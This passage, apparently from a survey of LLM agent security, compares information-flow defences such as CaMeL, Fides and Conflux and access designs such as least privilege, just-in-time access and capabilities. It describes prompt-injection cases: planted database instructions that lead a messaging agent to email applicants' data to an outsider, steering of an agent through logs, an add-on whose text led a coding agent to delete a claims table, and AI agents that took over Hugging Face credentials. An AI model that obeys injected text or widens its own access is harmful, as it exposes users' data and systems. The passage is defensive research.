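| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Label checks, with nothing hidden from the planning model | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

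Without the variables, once the planning model reads any untrusted text, its later decisions become untrusted too. Hiding the text in variables recovered some of the lost utility, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most of the calls and GPT-4o often misused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised Fides's travel score to 68%.

### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced the action

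Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, replace the trusted and untrusted labels with names. They use "principal" for a person or agent who can write information. The principal context is the set of principals whose information the agent has taken in during its current run, including the user who set the task. If C is that set, together with the authors of any data that determines the action's important details, Conflux allows action a only if

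P(u, a) holds for every u in C

where P(u, a) means that the organisation's existing access system lets u perform a.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report. Conflux allows the update only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. If the agent has also read a document from an outsider, Conflux blocks the update because the outsider doesn't have that permission. Conflux doesn't need to determine whether the document contains an injection.

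This prevents the escalation in a confused deputy attack. Reading more can only reduce the agent's permissions, so the order of the work matters. An agent can sometimes finish a sensitive action before it opens an outsider's document. Unlike CaMeL, Conflux lets Ben's report change the plan, as long as Ben has permission for whatever the agent does next.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof doesn't rule out data theft, because it doesn't cover messages. Conflux handles those with separate rules on who may see what. Permission for an action also doesn't make its details safe. If Ava and Ben may both make payments, the basic rule doesn't stop Ben's report from redirecting a payment that Ava requested. A Conflux extension checks such details, but only those that a tool's description marks as important.

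The proof also assumes an accurate record of everything that influenced the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an attacker who controls a message relay and holds back one colleague's message. Withholding the message changes what the agent does, but the attacker never appears in the record as an author.

The evaluation of Conflux so far is limited. A program called SLED checks the worst case by letting the language model propose any valid action and exploring what could follow. It found no violation in five models of the system, each with only 30 or 58 states. In a separate exercise with twelve generated environments, the search finished in only three, even at the lower of its two depth limits. The AgentDojo runs involved only reading data, so they don't test whether Conflux blocks harmful actions or preserves utility. Conflux is therefore supported by a conditional proof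 and small-scale checks, but nobody has yet shown how it performs in a working agent.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

An agent can't plan a repair before it has read the error log. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test this kind of work. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. In each, the agent must change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first.

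CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while an unprotected agent using GPT-4o completed 53%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks. Li and colleagues designed every task to require a change of plan, so a score near zero was predictable and is weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform in everyday work. They also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which removed one way to recover.

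AgentDojo, by contrast, is too easy for agents that fix their plans in advance, because most of its tasks don't need the plan to change. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks that do. Costa and colleagues class about 20 as dependent on data, probably because they include tasks where a plan could prepare for each outcome in advance.

Fides has a partial solution. The planning model can send the second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. A yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model receive the answer and act on it. An outsider can still influence the answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. If a repair agent's plan includes restarting a server when the log shows a certain fault, anyone who can write to the log may be able to cause a restart.

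Replanning also uses many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL-based version added 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent used, while the Fides-based version added 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step.

*Environment Steering* (2026) suggests that the fixed plan reduces utility more than the tracking does. Its data-flow rules raised average task success on AgentDyn by 6.5% and reduced attack success by 40.9%. However, AgentDyn often puts necessary information and an injection in the same document, so both have the same source. The rules therefore had to depend on content as well as source, which brings back some of the uncertainty of filtering.

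### Labels that block useful work

If every output inherits the labels of everything the model has read, a long task tends to end with all its data marked untrusted and confidential. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

Label checks can greatly reduce an agent's utility while appearing to add little security. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans before reading and keeps data between requests. In one configuration, adding label checks reduced utility from 53.0% to 29.0% and the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0%. The plan had already stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks. The checks are still needed against attacks that change a detail within a planned step, such as the false address for Bob.

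Tracking more precisely where data came from would help. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of deciding who had influenced an action, using 351 symbolic cases and no language model. Of these cases, 208 contained a task that could be done safely and 48 contained an opportunity for an attack.

| Whose permission the system checks | Safe tasks blocked, out of 208 | Openings left, out of 48 |
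|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 0 | 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 | 0 |
| The people who actually wrote it | 0 | 0 |

The last row requires a reliable record of authorship, which few organisations have for all their files.

A person can also correct an overly cautious label. Kolluri and colleagues let the user vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email listing ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. Their agent, Prudentia, is also given the policies and tries to take them into account when planning. It reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9. Users may review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but a user who vouches for the wrong email has approved everything the agent does because of it.

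Labels can miss influence as well as exaggerate it. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and, depending on what it finds, posts a message containing nothing secret in one of two public channels. The choice of channel still reveals something about the file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises Fides for ignoring this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues accepted the leak deliberately, because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly all public actions once the agent had read anything private.

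### Labels that disappear between systems

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a label can be lost even when every agent follows its rules. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on its tool calls. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

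The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

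The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. It was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL relied on boundary laundering. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, since the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit the boundary.

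Multi-CaMeL works because one developer controls every agent and the software between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and message queues for later work. In those cases, the label has to survive in storage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that everything an agent writes to memory or retrieves from it needs a label, since otherwise information can leak from one session into another. Conflux depends on a similar condition for documents:

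authors(sources) ⊆ authors(new document)

If this fails, Ava can copy an attacker's text into a new document that lists only her as its author. The attacker is then no longer in the principal context, and Conflux may allow an action it should refuse.

For lateral movement, this loss of labels matters more than rigid plans or excessive labels, which make an agent less useful. When a label is lost, a stranger's text looks trustworthy to the next system, which may have more privileges. Each route through shared state involves such a handover. A code repository normally records the agent as the author of its change but doesn't record the stranger whose issue prompted it. In the Cline case, even perfect tracking inside the agent would have ended at the build cache, leaving the nightly release job unable to detect that cached files might have come from a job that read strangers' issues.

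A label carries over from one system to another only if the first writes it, the storage preserves it, and the second reads and enforces it. Between organisations, the receiver must also decide whether to believe the label. A signature proves who attached it, but not that they chose the right one. The cautious default is to distrust unlabelled data, and Conflux refuses to act if the author of any input is unknown. Most existing files have no such label, so that default would block much ordinary work. A company will be tempted to trust its own repositories and caches, but attacks through shared files exploit that trust.

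Some records of origin already pass between systems, such as npm's record of where a package was built, but that record doesn't identify the people whose text influenced the code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation and signed changes from known maintainers could justify less restrictive labels. It also recommends using labels in addition to least privilege, which is sound advice because an agent without permission for an action still can't take it, even if the data has lost its label.

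## How do the three designs compare on the same agent?

The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, however well a company labels its data. Researchers have tested least privilege, just-in-time access and capabilities on different agents and tasks, so the test scores aren't directly comparable. Applying all three designs to one invented agent makes the differences easier to see.

### A maintenance agent with 63 targets

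Suppose a company has an agent that updates software and repairs servers. It has standing access to 20 code repositories, 3 cloud accounts and 40 servers, for a total of 63 targets. Its job involves only 16 of them: 5 repositories, 1 cloud account and 10 servers. Today it has to correct a setting in one repository and restart a program on one server, so it needs access to 2 targets.

| Design | Repositories | Cloud accounts | Servers | Total |
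|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 20 | 3 | 40 | 63 |
| Least privilege | 5 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Just-in-time access | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 at a time, up to 16 in turn |
| Capabilities | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, for named operations only |

Least privilege removes 47 targets. The other 16 remain because the company sets the agent's permissions once, to cover its whole job. Software that writes rules for each task, as Progent does, could reduce the number to 2 if the rules matched what the task required.

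With just-in-time access, the total depends on how the broker handles requests. If it automatically grants anything within the agent's job, a manipulated agent can work through all 16 targets, 2 at a time. With one-hour grants, this takes eight hours if each pair has to expire before the agent can get the next, but only minutes if the agent can return its access early and ask for more. If the broker grants access to a target only while a staff member has a ticket open for it, the agent can't go beyond today's 2.

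Capabilities cover the same two targets but also limit what the agent can do there. With an ordinary write token and SSH key, it could change any file in the repository and run any command that its account on the server allows. With capabilities, it can only propose a change to one settings file and restart one program. It can't read keys stored on the server, so it can't use them to reach other machines.

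The designs also differ in how long each target is exposed. Suppose the agent does four one-hour tasks a day, each with two targets. Standing access exposes 63 × 24 = 1,512 target-hours a day, and least privilege exposes 16 × 24 = 384. Just-in-time access exposes 4 × 2 = 8, as do capabilities that expire with the task. This shorter exposure helps less against an injection that the agent reads during a task, because both targets are open then.

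### What the agent can still damage

Even with capabilities, the agent can put a harmful value in the settings file or restart the program at a bad moment, because it needs permission for both operations to do its job. A rule could limit the setting to a safe range, but someone would have to know the range in advance.

Migdal describes a demonstration by the company Eve Security in which a coding agent made a harmful change of this kind. A developer asked the agent to carry out a ticket. The agent loaded an add-on for handling tickets, then followed instructions in the text it had loaded and deleted a database table of insurance claims. Nothing between the agent and the database checked whether the deletion made sense. Limiting the agent to a capability for reading and updating rows would have prevented the deletion, but a developer's ticket may well require permission to change the database's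 structure, which would have allowed it.

The count of 2 also leaves out every system that trusts the repository. Suppose 12 of the company's servers, including today's, automatically install new versions of the code from the repository. A harmful change could then affect 13 systems, counting the repository itself. The agent's least-privilege list has only ten servers, so at least two of the 12 are servers it has no permission to enter.

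None of the three designs removes those connections, because they belong to the installation process, not the agent. The company could require a person to approve each change, though a well-disguised change may pass review. It could also install new versions on one server first and wait before updating the rest, which would limit the damage from a fault that shows up quickly.

### The published cases, step by step

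The table below applies the three designs to steps from the Cline, cloud and Hugging Face cases. "Narrowed" means the step still works but gives less access or works for less time. Entries marked S are supported by a source that reports what the control did, recommends it as a remedy or blames its absence. Entries marked I are inferences.

In the Cline and cloud cases, the designs would have restricted the operator's own agent. The agents that entered Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so the designs would instead have restricted the accounts and services those agents took over.

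| Documented step | Least privilege | Just-in-time access | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline: the agent could run commands on its machine | Stopped (S) | Unaffected (I) | Stopped (I) |
| Cline: the agent's job could alter the shared build cache | Unaffected (S) | Unaffected (I) | Unaffected (I) |
| Cline: a nightly token could publish a production version | Stopped (S) | Unaffected (I) | Stopped (I) |
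| Cline: the stolen token still worked days later | Narrowed (I) | Stopped (S) | Narrowed (I) |
| Orca's test: a machine's tag led an agent to run a tool | Narrowed (S) | Unaffected (I) | Narrowed (I) |
| AgentCore: a sandbox could reveal its role's credentials | Narrowed (S) | Narrowed (I) | Stopped (I) |
| Hugging Face: the storage account could start programs across the cluster | Stopped (S) | Unaffected (I) | Stopped (I) |
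| Hugging Face: stolen service credentials opened more systems | Narrowed (S) | Narrowed (S) | Narrowed (I) |
| Hugging Face: one credential gave administrator rights on several clusters | Narrowed (S) | Unaffected (I) | Narrowed (I) |
| Hugging Face: a stolen signing key produced valid tokens | Narrowed (S) | Unaffected (S) | Unaffected (I) |

Khan recommended removing the Cline agent's tools for running commands and changing files. He also advised Cline to publish nightly versions under a separate package name, with a separate account and credentials that worked only for that package. Least privilege did not protect the cache, which remained open even though Cline had already restricted the job's repository token. Khan recommended that release jobs stop using cached files, which removes the shared component instead of limiting anyone's permissions. Capabilities would have helped only if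 GitHub had required one to use the cache.

The entry for the old token rests on Cline's own remedy, a move to short-lived credentials for npm publishing.

For the cloud cases, Orca Security advises companies to assume that someone will eventually compromise the model, and to limit what the compromised model can do. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends limiting every role to least privilege, and giving a code sandbox no role when its code doesn't need to call AWS. The AgentCore component that runs the agent itself still requires a role.

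In response to the Hugging Face intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. trackr.live considers the storage account's broad permissions the most damaging authorization mistake in the case. noze attributes the shared credential's administrator rights to a setup error.

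A stolen signing key is harder to defend against. Least privilege gives some protection if a service makes its own decision about what the token's holder may do, because it can then reject even a correctly signed token. Short lifetimes give no protection while services still trust the key, and signed capabilities would have the same problem if the thief had the key that signs them.

Capabilities stop four of the ten steps, more than either of the other designs. But every entry in their column is an inference, because nobody in these cases used them, and such inferences tend to be based on a design that works perfectly. Sources support nine entries for least privilege, though mostly with advice that nobody has tested against the same attack.

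Just-in-time access stops only one step, but an important one. If Cline's publishing credential had expired within minutes, the thief would have had to publish immediately or steal another credential.

### What each design costs

| Cost | Least privilege | Just-in-time access | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing policies | One list per agent, with updates when its job changes | The same list, plus rules on when to grant access | Rules for each operation and often for its details |
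| Delay | Almost none | Short if software approves, long if a person does | Very short for each check |
| Approvals | When the agent's job changes | For unusual requests | For new recipients, destinations or operations |
| Blocked legitimate work | Rare tasks outside the list | Urgent tasks when the broker or an approver is unavailable | Tasks that nobody foresaw |
| Fit with SSH | Accounts with limited rights | Certificates that expire | A broker that runs only permitted commands |
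| Fit with cloud accounts | Narrow roles | Temporary sessions | A gateway in front of the provider's interface |
| Fit with repositories | Tokens for selected repositories | Tokens issued for each job | A gateway that checks files and operations |

The need for policies is probably the biggest drawback of any design that narrows access to a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can write this policy until the user makes the request.

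A follow-up request, such as a summary of the issue, is harder to handle because the software needs a new policy after the agent has read text from outsiders. The software can clear the agent's memory of the conversation before working out the policy, which is safe but makes the agent less useful. Otherwise, the outsiders' text may influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing policies in formal languages, so that software can work out how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges. Progent does a version of this by comparing old and new rules.

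The maintenance agent's fixed list of 16 targets avoids the problem. Someone reviews the list once, then again when the job changes. However, all 16 targets remain open during a task that needs only 2.

The checks take little time. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured one to two microseconds for each DelegateGuard decision. Waiting for a person takes much longer. At two requests per task and four tasks a day, the maintenance agent makes eight requests a day. A company with 50 such agents would have 400, and if one in ten needed a person's approval, staff would have to consider 40 a day. A team that is always on duty may be able to manage that, but it is enough to make approving requests a habit.

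Short-lived credentials also create a lot of records. Programs renew their tokens all day, so trackr.live warns that alerting on every token request would produce so many alerts that security staff would soon turn them off. With one-hour tokens, 300 programs would make at least 7,200 requests a day. Checking each request against the programs on the server that sent it would reduce the number of alerts, but requires an up-to-date list of which programs run where, and trackr.live notes that such lists often stop updating without anyone noticing.

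A design blocks less legitimate work when its policies fit that work well. In a test of complete tasks with a live model, agents under DelegateGuard finished all 45 legitimate tasks, and the system refused none of their proper actions. But each of the five kinds of work had only one legitimate destination, and the researchers wrote the policies themselves. A maintenance agent investigating an unfamiliar fault would be a much harder test.

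Cline could protect its tokens by not using a cache in its release jobs, which Khan estimates would slow them by only a few minutes.

Existing systems fit least privilege and just-in-time access best, since SSH, cloud providers and code hosts already support limited accounts and temporary credentials. Capabilities usually require a gateway, which must receive actions in a form that rules can describe. Christodorescu and colleagues note that browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and that rules about clicks are of little use. They describe ceLLMate, which instead applies rules to the requests the browser sends to a website. It works only on sites whose developers supply information about what each request does.

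The companies in these cases have said more about the controls they added than about the burden of running them. Hugging Face's disclosure, for example, gives no figures for delays, staff time or blocked work. Most measurements of delay and blocked work come from researchers testing their own systems, usually with policies they wrote themselves. Those tests don't cover the months in which staff change jobs, services move and nobody updates the policy, when the burden is likely to be greater.

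### Using the designs together

A company doesn't have to choose one design. Let L be the operations that the agent's permanent limits allow, J(t) those for which it has temporary access at time t, and K those that its capabilities cover. A gateway can then allow an operation a only if

a ∈ L ∩ J(t) ∩ K

For the maintenance agent, L covers the 16 targets, J(t) covers today's 2 until the task ends, and K covers one change to a file and one restart. A company that uses all three limits has a backup if one fails. If the broker approves every request and the capability rules are too loose, L still keeps the agent to the 16 targets. If someone forgets to remove old targets from L, the ticket requirement still keeps the agent to today's 2.

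The limits back each other up only if they fail independently. If software drafts all three from the text of a ticket, anyone who can edit the ticket could widen all of them at once. It is safer if a person sets L in advance, the broker checks a fact the agent can't change, such as who is on duty, and the service's owner defines the operations in K.

All three limits should refuse anything that no rule permits. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that AWS and SANS treat instructions to the model as suggestions and default refusal as the actual control. An instruction not to touch other servers may make a mistake less likely, but a server can reject the agent's credential whether or not the model follows the instruction.

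The system that applies a change should also check it. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's build system withstood the agents' proposed change because it checked what the change would do, instead of trusting it for coming from a known application. The same kind of check could protect the 12 servers that install code from the maintenance agent's repository.

A company could start by removing the 47 unnecessary targets, because that requires a review but little new software. Replacing permanent keys with temporary ones could come next, because it also protects against leaks unrelated to agents. Capabilities take more effort to set up, so the company could use them first for operations that are hard to reverse, such as publishing software or deleting data. It has reason to adopt them sooner if its agent hands work to other agents, since each handover could pass on too much authority.

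### Failures that all three share

A wrong policy defeats any of the designs, because the software permits whatever the policy allows. In the DelegateGuard tests, a policy that allowed one unnecessary outside destination let most of the attacks succeed. The mistake didn't block any legitimate work, so nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

The same kind of mistake could go unnoticed in the maintenance agent's list, because nobody complains about a server that shouldn't be on it. Companies therefore have to look for excess permissions, for example by comparing the list with the systems the agent has used.

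The gateway can't enforce its rules on actions that don't pass through it. BeyondTrust warns about a permission in AgentCore that lets its holder run commands directly on the agent's machine, bypassing the agent, the model and the customer's safety controls. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for the service includes this permission, so an administrator may grant it unintentionally. BeyondTrust recommends denying it to everyone in the organisation except a short list of approved identities. The maintenance agent would have a similar weakness if its machine kept an old SSH key, because a program there could use the key to log in to a server without going through the broker.

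The destination system may also accept only coarse tokens. For example, the company may want the agent only to restart one program, but the server's only suitable account may have full administrator rights. A broker can hold that account's key and run only the permitted command. This protects the server from a manipulated agent, but anyone who takes over the broker would have full control of every server whose key it holds.

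Hugging Face's connector had this weakness, with one administrator credential for many clusters. Once the agents had the credential, they could use it directly on the clusters, so better rules in the connector would not have helped. To fix this, the owner of the receiving system has to create narrower accounts, as Khan proposed for Cline's nightly releases. If another company owns the service, the customer may have to wait for that company to offer tokens with narrower permissions.
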